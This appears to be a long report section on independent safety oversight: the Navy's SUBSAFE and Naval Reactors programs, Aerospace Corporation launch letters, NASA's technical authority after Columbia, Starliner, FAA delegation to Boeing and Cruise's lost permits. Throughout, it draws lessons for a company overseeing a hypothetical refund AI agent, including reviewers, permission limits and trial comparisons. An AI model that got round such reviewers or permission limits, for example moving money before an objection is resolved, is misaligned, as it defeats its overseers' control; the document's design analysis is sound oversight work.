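### What the loss record can show

Sullivan counted 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, while Leveson counts 15. After SUBSAFE began, the Navy lost only USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE certified, and by 2011, when Leveson's book appeared, no certified submarine had been lost.

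Scorpion had been due for a major overhaul in 1967, but the Navy wanted submarines back at sea quickly because of the Cold War. The Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, allowed a shorter overhaul and deferred the SUBSAFE inspections. Scorpion did not get the new valve controls and emergency ballast system that the Navy had judged necessary after Thresher. According to an account in the Congressional Record (1999), leaking valves restricted Scorpion to 300 feet, 200 feet shallower than the SUBSAFE limit.

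According to the Congressional Record, the Navy's inquiry into Scorpion's loss reached no firm conclusion. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have addressed, and Leveson thinks the most likely cause was an explosion of one of the submarine's own torpedoes. Scorpion can fairly be left out when asking whether certified submarines sink, but any judgment of how well the Navy kept to the program under pressure should include it. Four years after Thresher, one senior officer could still postpone the inspections, and Scorpion went to sea without a certificate.

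The average of one loss every three years also exaggerates the contrast with the years after 1963. Only three losses on Leveson's list came after World War II, in 1949, 1958 and 1963, or roughly one every six years. At that rate the Navy would have lost six or seven more submarines by 2003, but it lost one. If losses occur at random, the chance of losing so few is only about 1 percent.

Safety probably improved, but these figures can't show how much of the improvement was due to SUBSAFE. Submarine designs, training and the number of vessels at sea may also have changed. The earlier list covers every cause other than combat, while SUBSAFE deals only with flooding and recovery.

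An accident in 2005 provides more direct evidence. USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain head-on, and one crew member died. The bow was badly damaged, but the pressure hull held, the emergency ballast system worked and the submarine returned to port under its own power. SUBSAFE certifies these abilities, though one accident can't show what would have happened to an uncertified submarine.

### Naval Reactors and long tenure

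Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors in 1948, and by 2003 it was responsible for 103 reactors. The Board credited the nuclear Navy with more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident.

At Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, which is not left to a separate department. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, the program's director called this arrangement "mainstreamed". His staff first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable, and only then looked for one that fitted the budget and schedule. He also kept a small group of safety analysts, partly to check that the program was not "normalizing" threats.

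Naval Reactors differs from the authority that recommendation R7.5-1 called for, which would have no responsibility for program cost. Bowman's duties included procurement and financial management, and if his engineers needed more time or money, he had to ask for it. Naval Reactors is independent of the fleet that operates the ships, but it manages its own costs and deadlines. Part of its protection comes from the director's rank and term. A 1982 presidential order, which Congress later put into law, made the director a four-star admiral with an eight-year term, and the Board described eight years as the minimum.

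When engineers disagreed, Bowman's staff brought both sides to him before he decided, and he said he gave the minority view the same weight as the consensus. If nobody disagreed, Naval Reactors expected managers to look for weaknesses themselves. During Columbia's flight, by contrast, the worried emails engineers exchanged about the foam strike never reached the Mission Management Team.

Naval Reactors relies on long tenure rather than rotation. In 2003 the senior managers under Bowman averaged more than 25 years in the program, and nearly all the headquarters staff had joined straight from college. An engineer who helped design a component could be responsible for it years later, when it was in service. People who stay that long remember why a requirement exists, but they may also share assumptions about what is normal that no outsider has ever questioned.

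The program tries to counter this by moving key headquarters staff into field positions, where they see how the equipment and training work in practice. This gives insiders a fresh view, but it doesn't bring in outsiders. The program also teaches its staff about other organizations' failures. Between 1996 and 2003, more than 5,000 people in the program studied the lessons of the Challenger accident. Because Naval Reactors has had no reactor accidents, its record can't show whether long tenure helped or the program succeeded despite it. Auditing and inspection, where reviewers change far more often, offer better evidence on rotation.

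### The Aerospace Corporation's letter

Before each launch it supports, the Aerospace Corporation sends the Air Force a letter confirming that the rocket is ready to fly. Johnson (2003), in *Statement of Mr. Ray F. Johnson*, traced the practice to the late 1970s. He was responsible for the letter as the company's vice president for launch operations.

The work behind the letter usually begins while the rocket is still a concept. Aerospace engineers review thousands of components, procedures and test reports, and check the contractor's results against their own computer models. Some of the engineers work at the factory and the launch site. After the flight, they analyze data they collected independently. NASA's safety staff lacked the means to do such work. Aerospace also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch, the reverse of what happened during Columbia's flight.

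An Air Force commander makes the final launch decision and remains responsible for it. The letter does not give Aerospace a veto, but a commander who overruled the company would be launching against a formal written judgment. The Board described Aerospace as "uniquely independent" and free of schedule and cost pressure. The company is independent of the rocket manufacturers, since it makes no products and does not compete with them for contracts. It is less independent of the Air Force, because the center that manages its work also decides whether to launch.

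The Board wrote that Aerospace's involvement had reduced engineering errors, resulting in a failure rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. These figures are consistent with a large benefit but can't establish one. They came from a briefing by Aerospace, and the Board did not give the number of launches, the years covered or the definition of a failure. A rate of 14.6 percent could mean 6 failures in 41 launches, in which case one or two accidents would change it considerably. The two groups may also have flown different rockets, and a new design is likely to fail more often than an established one. The Air Force may also have spent more on testing. A fair comparison would use the same type of rocket in the same years, with and without Aerospace's checks.

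Aerospace's involvement did not prevent a series of failures in 1998 and 1999. In April 1999, a Titan IV rocket left an $800 million military satellite in a useless orbit because somebody had entered a number in the guidance software as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. Aerospace was monitoring the project, and another company was independently checking the flight software. Signs of the error appeared before launch, but nobody understood them. Leveson argues that several layers of checking can make people overconfident, because each group expects another to catch the mistake. Johnson blamed the failures of those years partly on poor teamwork, and an outside review found that the government had dismantled its oversight too early.

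### What an agent program could copy

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002) quoted congressional auditors who praised Naval Reactors for its focused mission, strong leadership and clear lines of authority. A company could give all three to whoever reviews its AI agents, but other conditions behind the Navy and Air Force programs would be harder to reproduce.

The Navy works with stable technology. A class of nuclear ships may serve for more than 50 years, so engineers can learn its weaknesses and keep using what they learn. Even so, the Navy had to change the SUBSAFE criteria 37 times in the first 11 years. An agent can change much faster, and earlier test results may no longer apply after its developer updates the underlying model. The company could repeat its tests after each update, but it could not spend years on them the way the Navy does with a new submarine.

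The Navy is also the only customer for its submarines. It writes the requirements, and it can inspect a shipyard's records and refuse the finished vessel. A company that deploys an agent has similar control over the agent's permissions, but usually buys the model from a developer with many other customers. The refund company could demand a record of every payment, but probably couldn't demand records of how the developer trained the model.

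Experts are also hard to find, because nobody has spent 25 years working on modern AI agents. Even the Navy was at risk of losing expertise, and Sullivan told Congress that staff cuts had made him worry about the quality of future oversight. A narrow purpose like SUBSAFE's would make the shortage easier to manage. A reviewer certifying that a refund agent can't send large sums to strangers needs to know about payments and fraud but doesn't have to understand everything the model can do.

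An agent program may be able to tolerate delay better than the Navy, because clerks can approve refunds by hand while a reviewer investigates, whereas the fleet cannot use a submarine that is in a shipyard. It is less certain that managers will accept the longer queue. Even after losing 129 people on Thresher, the Navy shortened Scorpion's overhaul four years later.

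## NASA after 2003: setting up, changing and testing the technical authority

NASA needed a detailed plan for an independent technical authority before the shuttle could fly again. It began setting up the authority while engineers were still modifying the fuel tank, and assigned it to individual experts. About a year later a new Administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into the engineering organizations at NASA's field centers, where it has stayed.

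### Warrants for named experts

The Administrator, who heads NASA, delegated authority over technical requirements to the Chief Engineer, who passed it on through technical warrants issued to named people rather than posts. The shuttle program had separate warrant holders for the orbiter, propulsion and ground operations, and another expert held the warrant for the International Space Station. Other warrants covered engineering disciplines across the agency.

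Warrant holders set the requirements in their area and ruled on any request to depart from them. They also had to make sure that engineers analyzed the hazards, and they gave their position at reviews before a flight. But NASA's list of their duties did not include deciding what counted as an anomaly. That power would have mattered most in October 2002, when managers chose not to treat the foam loss on STS-112 as an anomaly.

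Warrant holders did not report to a program manager, and their pay came from a central pool instead of a program's budget. They relied on engineers elsewhere in NASA, known as trusted agents, who charged that work to the same pool. The pool protected the experts from any single program, but they still depended on the programs as a group because the directorates that ran those programs had to supply the pool's resources.

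A warrant holder's authority equaled a program manager's only on questions of human safety. The program manager still balanced cost against schedule, and if the manager and the warrant holder disagreed about safety, either could take the dispute to Headquarters. A limit like this tends to lead to arguments about what counts as a safety question. Shuttle managers had treated foam damage as a maintenance matter for years, and under that classification a warrant holder would not have had equal authority over it.

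NASA also created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC), which brings together specialists from around the agency to examine urgent or difficult technical problems. NASA had begun work on it before the Columbia Board published its report. The NESC could assess a program's engineering independently, but it did not control the requirements and could not stop a flight.

### The Task Group's verdict and seven of its members

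In July 2003 NASA's Administrator set up an outside group to check how the agency was carrying out the 15 recommendations the Board wanted completed before the next launch. This group, the Return to Flight Task Group (2005), concluded that NASA had fully met the Board's intent on 12 of them, including the plan for reorganizing. It approved of the technical authority because someone free of the program's budget and schedule pressure would now rule on waivers.

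That judgment was about the plan, but the Task Group called the actual changes "mixed". People inside NASA still resisted the technical authority, and the group thought it would take time to see whether the new process could overcome their resistance. The Board had also wanted the centers' safety offices to report directly to Headquarters. NASA openly declined, and the Task Group sympathized with NASA. The group did not count culture as a condition for flying and refused to judge whether the next flight would be safe.

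Seven members of the Return to Flight Task Group thought the official assessments, taken one at a time, gave too favorable a picture. They wrote their own observations before the launch of STS-114, the first flight after the accident, and added them to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They agreed that the improvements were real, but they complained that managers still set launch dates before they understood the work, built hardware before they had written the requirements, and accepted a "best effort" when they could not meet a standard.

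The limit on debris from the fuel tank is one of their examples. Early computer models suggested that the carbon panels on the orbiter's wings could withstand an impact of 1,500 foot-pounds. Nobody had validated the models, but NASA turned the number into a requirement, and the tank project modified its tanks to meet it. Tests then showed that real panels could not reliably survive an impact that large. Ralph Roe of the NESC had formally asked the program to pause so that reviewers could evaluate the models, but the program ignored him. The NESC later carried out limited reviews.

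The seven also described how people avoided waivers. After years of criticism for having too many, the shuttle program was reluctant to add more. The tank project therefore listed the gaps in its certification in a "Verification Limitations Document", which it said would remove the need for waivers. At a review in February 2005, a senior program manager said that items did not need certification to fly and that "we can even get waivers for the safety cert if need be". Nobody at the table objected. By the time of the readiness review for STS-114, the program's documents contained 11 definitions of "waiver", 7 of "deviation" and 5 of "exception".

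These habits would weaken a technical authority whose main power is to rule on waivers. The refund company would have the same problem if its reviewer had to approve every "permission increase" and the manager started calling those increases "configuration updates".

Schedule pressure also continued after the accident. NASA moved the launch date of STS-114 more than a dozen times in two and a half years, and for much of that time the launch was supposedly only a few months away. Engineers told the Task Group that they would have chosen different solutions if they had known how long the shuttle would be grounded. NASA kept one tile-repair material because it would be available soon, although nobody thought it was the best choice.

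In the spring of 2005 the shuttle program was prepared to fly even though engineers knew that ice could break off the tank. Griffin, who had just taken over as head of NASA, made managers treat the ice as potentially critical debris, and NASA delayed the launch until July to install a heater. Crippen and colleagues believed that without him the shuttle might have flown with a danger that the program knew about but had not acknowledged. His intervention worked, but a technical authority should catch such dangers so that the head of the agency doesn't have to.

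The seven acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight and had gone beyond their official task. They also directed their criticism mainly at the shuttle program's leaders, and the warrants were too new to judge by results. But warrant holders would have to confront the behavior the seven described, which had continued through two years of close outside scrutiny.

### A simulation of success and collapse

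NASA asked researchers at MIT to assess the risks in its plan for the technical authority. They used a method called system dynamics, which represents an organization as a set of quantities, such as launch rate, safety budget and staff experience, that affect one another over time. Some of the links form reinforcing loops, which amplify a change, and others form balancing loops, which counteract it.

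The researchers had already built a simple model of how NASA came to lose Columbia. In the model, meeting the launch schedule raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more often. Fixing safety problems made people complacent, so they cut back on safety work. Accidents followed only years later, and until then the cuts seemed harmless. This suggested that safety needs the closest scrutiny when a program seems most successful.

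To study the technical authority, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) linked nine smaller models, which they described in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*. One represented the authority itself, including its resources, its credibility and its ability to attract good engineers. Others covered the aging of the shuttles, the launch rate and how well NASA learned from incidents. They ran the combined model 200 times, randomly varying the inputs for the authority by up to 30 percent in either direction each time.

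More than 75 percent of the runs ended in success. In those runs, the authority quickly became effective. Its effectiveness then declined slowly as a long period without trouble made safety look like a solved problem and managers moved resources elsewhere. The decline leveled off, and risk stayed low for decades.

In the remaining runs the authority also started well but soon collapsed. It lacked enough staff, money or support, so its work had no lasting effect and it lost credibility. Good engineers then had less reason to join, which weakened it further. Once accidents began, the simulated NASA spent more on safety, but by then the authority had too little standing to use the money. Its overworked staff granted many waivers to keep the shuttles flying.

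Workload caused part of this collapse. When more incidents needed investigation, the staff at first kept the backlog under control by working faster. Past a certain point, they cut corners, their fixes became less effective and the backlog grew faster. The researchers thought NASA could reduce this danger by spreading technical decisions among more people.

In the model, the number of accumulated waivers grew large only after risk had started to climb steeply, so it was a late warning sign. The number of incidents under investigation rose at the same time as the risk and gave an earlier warning, but it could mislead because people might not tell the warrant holders about problems. Dulac and colleagues also suggested watching whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, since employees know which jobs carry influence.

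These results come from simulations. The 75 percent figure depends on the starting values the researchers chose and on the 30 percent range, so it does not mean that NASA's authority had a three-in-four chance of success. Less favorable values could have produced more collapses. Each run covered 1,000 months, or about 83 years, far longer than NASA planned to fly the shuttle. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) explains that the researchers themselves inserted an incident near the end of the runs, so its timing was not a prediction. They drew on accident reports and their own knowledge of NASA, so the model partly reproduces what they already believed about the agency. If those beliefs are right, the model shows that the same organizational design can succeed or fail depending on its resources and support.

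Another finding, which did not depend on the simulations, was that NASA's plan protected warrant holders from budget and schedule pressure but not the trusted agents, who worked on projects as well as for the warrant holders. The warrant holders would therefore be basing their decisions on analysis by people who were not independent.

### Griffin moves the authority to the centers

Griffin changed the system after STS-114. In early 2006, he wrote to NASA executives that technical authority would run through the directors of the field centers, such as the Johnson Space Center, and that program managers would belong to a separate chain of command. Both chains led to the Administrator. The centers' existing engineering managers and a chief engineer for each project replaced the warrant holders.

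Griffin wanted three separate certifications before a flight:

1. The technical authority certifies that the requirements are good enough for safe operation.
2. The program manager certifies that the program has met them.
3. The safety organization certifies that the program manager has complied.

The 1,500 foot-pound limit shows why somebody has to certify the requirements themselves. The Task Group judged that the tank project had met the requirement it was given. The project's manager could honestly have certified that, and a safety officer could have confirmed it, even though the orbiter's panels could not survive the impact the requirement allowed. Only a technical authority that checked whether the limit was right would have found the problem.

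Griffin also limited the authority. A few weeks later he wrote that some people at the centers wrongly believed they owned all the requirements, including those that set a mission's goals. They could argue with a program about its goals, but the program would decide unless the Administrator's office overruled it, which he said would be "a big deal".

The two systems differed mainly in how close the authority was to the work.

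| | Warrant system | Center system |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the authority | Individual experts chosen by the Chief Engineer | Chief engineers and managers in each center's engineering organization |
| Who pays them | A central pool | A budget separate from the program's |
| Who does most of the analysis | Trusted agents who also work on projects | Engineers paid by the program |
| Who owns a requirement | The warrant holder | The organization responsible for that discipline |

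The argument for warrants is that an expert outside the project's chain of command can concentrate on safety and has no reason to please the people who want to launch. A warrant also makes clear who made a decision. But a few experts can't follow everything in a program as large as the shuttle, and they may learn of a problem only when someone tells them. They also need the cooperation of organizations that may resent them, as the Task Group had found.

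Under the center system, the authority belongs to engineers who already know the hardware and attend the meetings. A chief engineer can consult a whole engineering department, and people know which chain of command is responsible for a decision. But the authority is less independent of the programs it checks. Centers rely on programs for much of their work, so a director may hesitate to obstruct an important one. Engineers who work beside a project every day are also likely to adopt its idea of what is normal.

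The safety record can't show which system was better. NASA flew the shuttle only once before it began to replace the warrants. The shuttle then made 21 more flights without losing a crew, but it had also made 87 in a row without losing one between the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

### What the authority can block

NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, written for its staff around 2007, explain how the center system works. Three technical authorities cover engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical matters. Their representatives sit on a program's decision-making boards but receive separate funding, and center engineering managers, not the program, assess the engineering representatives' performance.

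Technical authorities have the most power when a program asks for relief from a requirement that NASA or one of its centers has imposed. The technical authority's decision is binding, but the program can withdraw the request or appeal. An appeal goes up both chains of command until someone resolves it, if necessary the Administrator.

A program has more freedom with requirements it has set for itself. Suppose NASA requires a certain safety factor for a pressure tank, and a project adds extra margin because its technology is risky. The project can later drop the extra margin, but it needs the technical authority's approval to go below NASA's minimum. This is sensible, because projects would be reluctant to set stricter limits if they could never relax them. It also means that it matters a great deal who set a requirement. The rule against shedding debris was in the shuttle program's own top-level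 specification, so managers might have claimed the right to relax it, although Griffin's principle that the technical authority sets safety requirements would have counted against them. The refund company would have to decide in advance whether the original $50 limit belonged to the manager or the reviewer.

When a technical authority disagrees with a program's decision, the program manager can usually proceed "at risk" while the dispute continues. The manager must first tell the next level of both the program and technical authority chains, and NASA wants people to resolve the disagreement before proceeding whenever possible. Proceeding may do little harm if the dispute is about a drawing that engineers can revise. It is much more dangerous when the decision is hard to reverse, as it would be if an AI agent sent money to strangers before anyone had resolved its reviewer's objection.

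NASA also allowed some engineering authorities to serve as the program's systems engineering manager, with the program manager's agreement. The agency recognized that this conflicted with its principle that people cannot grade their own work, so it required the Chief Engineer to approve each case. It also barred anyone with both jobs from granting waivers of NASA's or a center's requirements. That person needed another engineer's agreement to relax a requirement set at their own level. These restrictions cover formal decisions, but they can't ensure that people will look as hard for weaknesses in work they manage as they would in somebody else's.

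### The 2018 review

In February 2017 NASA began an internal review to find out whether the arrangement still met the Columbia Board's intent. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records that the review team first recommended narrowing the scope of the formal authority. After comments from across the agency, senior managers rejected this in April 2018. They kept the existing structure and the independent funding, and asked for clearer descriptions of who was responsible for what.

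An attempt to narrow the authority 15 years after the accident resembles the slow decline that occurred within the MIT simulation's successful runs. It is only weak evidence of such a decline, because NASA rejected the proposal and the team may have had good reasons to simplify the system.

The managers also told NASA's chief financial officer to work out the minimum number of technical authority posts that needed independent funding and to look for funding gaps. NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018), which they approved that September, described the health and medical authority's funding as at risk and set a February 2019 deadline for a remedy.

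The review also led NASA to change how employees register disagreement. In 2020 NASA renamed the "Dissenting Opinion" a "Formal Dissent", because "opinion" implied that a dissent could rest on something other than data. It is fair to ask dissenters for data only if they can get it, for example by requiring a test. The engineers who worried about Columbia's wing had little data because managers had not obtained the pictures the engineers wanted.

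### Starliner

On June 5, 2024, the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off on the first crewed flight of Starliner, a spacecraft Boeing built to carry crews to the International Space Station. As it approached the station, propulsion problems left it temporarily unable to maneuver, but it regained control and docked. NASA had planned a mission of 8 to 14 days, but Starliner stayed in space for 93 days while engineers studied flight data and ran tests on the ground. It then returned without a crew, and the astronauts came back in March 2025 on a SpaceX craft.

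NASA chartered an independent team in February 2025 to investigate Boeing's Starliner test flight and published the team's report a year later. The investigators blamed a combination of hardware failures, gaps in testing and qualification, leadership mistakes and a cultural breakdown. Wattles reports in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’* that they also found "critical vulnerabilities" in NASA's oversight of the program. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Administrator Jared Isaacman told reporters that the most troubling failure was not hardware.

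Isaacman said that NASA had let its goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission. In a letter quoted by The Space Review, he wrote that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds" and had created a culture of mistrust. The pressure came from wanting to keep a second supplier, whereas before Columbia it had come from the countdown to the space station's Node 2. A separate budget and chain of command are poor protection against this newer kind of pressure, since an engineer who is independent of the program may still share the agency's wish for it to succeed.

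The decision to bring Starliner back empty was nevertheless cautious. NASA gathered more data, kept the crew on the station and accepted a public embarrassment for the program. The astronauts could wait safely for another spacecraft, an advantage that Columbia's managers lacked.

It is harder to tell how much the technical authorities contributed to that decision. NASA did not say in its announcement whether any of them had formally dissented or whether managers had overruled them earlier. NASA may need reviewers with a fresher view of the program if the authorities raised no objection, but if they objected and were overruled, they may need more power or a faster route to the Administrator.

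NASA did not declare the flight a Type A mishap until February 2026, 20 months after the launch. Type A is its most serious category and includes the Challenger and Columbia accidents. NASA based the decision on the loss of maneuverability and the financial damage. Isaacman said the difficulties during docking had been "very apparent", and NASASpaceflight described the change as retroactive. As with the foam in 2002, the people classifying the event belonged to an organization that had reasons to prefer a milder classification.

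NASA promised to take corrective actions and hold its leaders accountable, and said Starliner would fly its next mission only when ready. NASA announced no change to the technical authority.

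## Boeing and Cruise: regulators that took permissions back

NASA's technical authorities work for the agency that flies the spacecraft, whereas Boeing and Cruise answered to outside regulators that took back permissions they had granted. In 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, stopped Boeing from certifying some of its own finished airliners. It returned that power in stages, the last in July 2026. California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, in October 2023, and Cruise never got them back.

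### How Boeing's employees came to work for the FAA

Before an airliner can carry passengers, the FAA has to approve its design. Each airplane also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA has too few people to do all this work, so it lets manufacturers' employees do part of it on the agency's behalf. The company pays these employees, but when they act for the FAA they are legally separate from the company and must be independent of it. Boeing has more than 1,000 of them, who inspect parts, approve designs and witness tests.

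Regulators have good reasons to delegate. A manufacturer's engineers know the product better than any visiting inspector, and aviation regulators around the world rely on them. The FAA meant to hand over low-risk, well-understood work so that its staff could concentrate on what was new or critical to safety. The system also had an excellent safety record, with one passenger death on US airlines between 2010 and 2018.

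The FAA delegated most of the certification tasks for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the agency delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the airplane, it had delegated 79 of 91, almost nine-tenths. These counts don't show how much each task mattered, and a regulator may reasonably delegate more as a design matures. But several investigations concluded that the FAA had delegated work it should have kept.

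The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier models, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. A single faulty sensor could set it off, and most pilots did not know it existed. On October 29, 2018, false readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea. The same thing happened on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

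The House Transportation Committee found several cases in which Boeing employees who performed checks on the FAA's behalf knew of a safety concern and did not report it to the agency. Some had raised their concerns inside Boeing, but no rule required them to tell the FAA. Boeing also did not have to report that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic.

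### Pressure on the people who did the checks

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who did this work, and 39 percent said they had experienced "undue pressure". DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, said that 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the numbers come from Boeing's own survey, so they don't depend on the committee's politics. They don't measure how often the pressure changed a decision.

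The pressure continued after the crashes. In 2021 the manager of the FAA office that oversees Boeing wrote to the company about interviews with members of the unit. Stars and Stripes (2021) quoted him as saying that Boeing's structure provided "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence". According to CBS News, one employee had to sit down with a manager and explain a refusal to approve something, and said that the company had then looked for another member of the unit to approve it. Employees have little power to block a request if the company can take it to a colleague instead.

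In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, a whistleblower named Kucera described a more basic conflict, in which he had to run engine tests for the FAA while he was also responsible for preparing the engines to pass them. NASA recognized the same danger when it restricted engineers who held both a technical authority post and a job in the program.

The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, also examined how the FAA had certified the MAX. HSToday reported that the inspector general concluded Boeing's process and structure did not ensure that the unit was independent enough. The FAA agreed to all 14 resulting recommendations but expected some of the work to last until late 2025.

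The FAA could also fine Boeing. In February 2021 it assessed $5.4 million in deferred penalties, and Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* describes a further $1.21 million settlement over two cases of alleged pressure or interference. These sums are small for a company that sells airliners, so withdrawing a permission that Boeing used for every delivery was potentially a stronger sanction.

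Congress ordered another review, and the expert panel published its findings in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel had read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. It found that separating the unit's management from the design engineers and business units had helped, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide furloughs. An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced the engineer's pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of the engineer's work for the FAA.

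Some of the reorganization had not taken effect in practice. Engineers told the panel that they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms were working, but the company provided none. The panel could therefore confirm that Boeing had changed its reporting structure on paper, but not whether employees had become freer to object.

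Some Boeing employees said the company's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews with the panel. The briefings may have made them more guarded, but are unlikely to have led them to exaggerate the risk of retaliation.

The FAA's independence was also in question. Its staff told the panel about disputes in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's own oversight team and members of Boeing's unit, without consulting them. In a 2020 survey that the House Transportation Committee obtained, 56 percent of staff in the FAA's aircraft certification service thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. A regulator's managers can come to share a manufacturer's priorities even though the manufacturer doesn't pay their salaries. The FAA announced in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024)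 that it accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including seven addressed to the FAA alone and two to the FAA and Boeing together.

### What the FAA withdrew and returned

The FAA never took away Boeing's whole authorization. It withdrew particular permissions and later returned them as its inspectors gathered evidence.

| Date | What the FAA did | Reason or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Grounded the 737 MAX | The second crash |
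| 2019 | Stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX | The two crashes |
| 2022 | Stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 787 | Problems with production quality |
| January 2024 | Limited MAX production to 38 a month | A panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight |
| September 2025 | Let Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 airplanes in alternating weeks | A review of production quality |
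| October 2025 | Raised the limit to 42 a month | Reviews of the manufacturing lines |
| May 2026 | Completed the review for 47 a month | A trial at that rate and a final "capstone" review |
| July 2026 | Let Boeing issue certificates for all MAX and 787 airplanes | Eight months of comparable inspection results |

In 2019 the FAA withdrew Boeing's permission to issue airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX airplanes, but this did little to address the cause of the crashes. An airworthiness certificate comes at the end of production. MCAS was a flaw in the approved design, so an inspector could have certified a perfectly built MAX because it matched that design. Issuing the certificates itself gave the FAA a closer look at each airplane, but the larger problem was how the agency had reviewed the design.

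The match was better for the 787 because the problem was in the factory. This case also matters because the FAA acted on poor production quality rather than a fatal crash.

The FAA later also became more involved in design reviews. When it approved the MAX-7, the smallest version of the airplane, in August 2026 after a process of almost a decade, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other critical areas. Boeing nevertheless kept its general authorization, which the FAA had renewed for three years from June 2025.

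### Testing Boeing in alternating weeks

When the FAA (2025) returned part of the certification work to Boeing, it had the company and its own inspectors issue certificates in alternating weeks. The agency could then compare what the two groups of inspectors found in the same factories. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that the findings had been comparable over the previous eight months, and it returned the work in full.

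This was better evidence than a clean record alone. If Boeing's employees had been overlooking defects under pressure, they would probably have reported fewer than the FAA did. Alternating by the week also made it harder for Boeing to keep the easy airplanes for itself. A company could test an agent similarly by letting it and the clerks handle refunds in alternate weeks. The rules for restoring an agent's permissions could require such a trial.

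The comparison had weaknesses. Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was watching, so its managers had a strong reason to leave the inspectors alone during the trial. They might behave differently after two years of normal deliveries. Two groups trained to look for the same defects can also miss the same problems. The FAA did not publish how many findings there were or how large a difference would have made it refuse, so outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding the test was.

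The FAA also argued that returning the work of issuing certificates for finished airplanes would give its inspectors more time to watch critical stages of assembly, where they could catch mistakes earlier. When a regulator with limited staff takes a permission back, it has to give up other work to do the new work. The FAA said it would keep auditing Boeing's production and observing whether employees could report problems without retaliation.

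A company can also influence the tests a regulator uses to decide whether to return a permission. The Senate Commerce Committee alleged that, during the recertification of the MAX, Boeing influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Those tests bore directly on the assumption about pilots that had proved dangerous in the original design. In the alternating weeks, by contrast, the FAA could compare its own inspectors' findings with Boeing's.

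### A limit on speed

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The plug was missing four bolts. The FAA then limited 737 MAX production to 38 airplanes a month, a step that Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production to 42 planes* (2025) called unprecedented.

The production limit let Boeing keep building but removed some of the incentive to hurry. Boeing had to persuade the FAA before it could build faster, so the burden of proof was on Boeing, as the Columbia investigators thought it should be for anyone seeking to expand. But the limit had little direct effect at first because, as Fortune (2025) reported, Boeing's output in 2024 fell well below it.

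The FAA's production limit mattered more as Boeing's output recovered. Boeing hoped to reach 42 aircraft a month during 2025, but American Machinist's *FAA Holding Up Boeing’s Production Rate* quoted the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, as saying that the review might not be as fast as Boeing would like. The FAA approved the increase in October, 21 months after setting the limit.

The next increase took about seven months. Boeing tested its production system at a rate of 47 a month before the FAA's final review, according to AviationPros. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* described faster production as crucial to paying down the company's debt. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, was highly confident that it would succeed. Within months, he said output was taking longer to stabilize because wing production had lagged, according to Airways Magazine's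 *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. The delay shows that a short trial at a new level can miss problems that appear when the work has to continue at that level. A slow ramp-up isn't a safety failure, and it may mean that Boeing was resisting the temptation to rush.

### Cruise loses its permits

Two California agencies regulated Cruise. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether its cars could drive on public roads without a person at the wheel, and the Public Utilities Commission decided whether they could carry paying passengers. On August 10, 2023, the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and its competitor Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, and the fire department had complained that driverless cars were getting in the way of its crews.

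A week later, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck that was responding to an emergency. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On the evening of October 2, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

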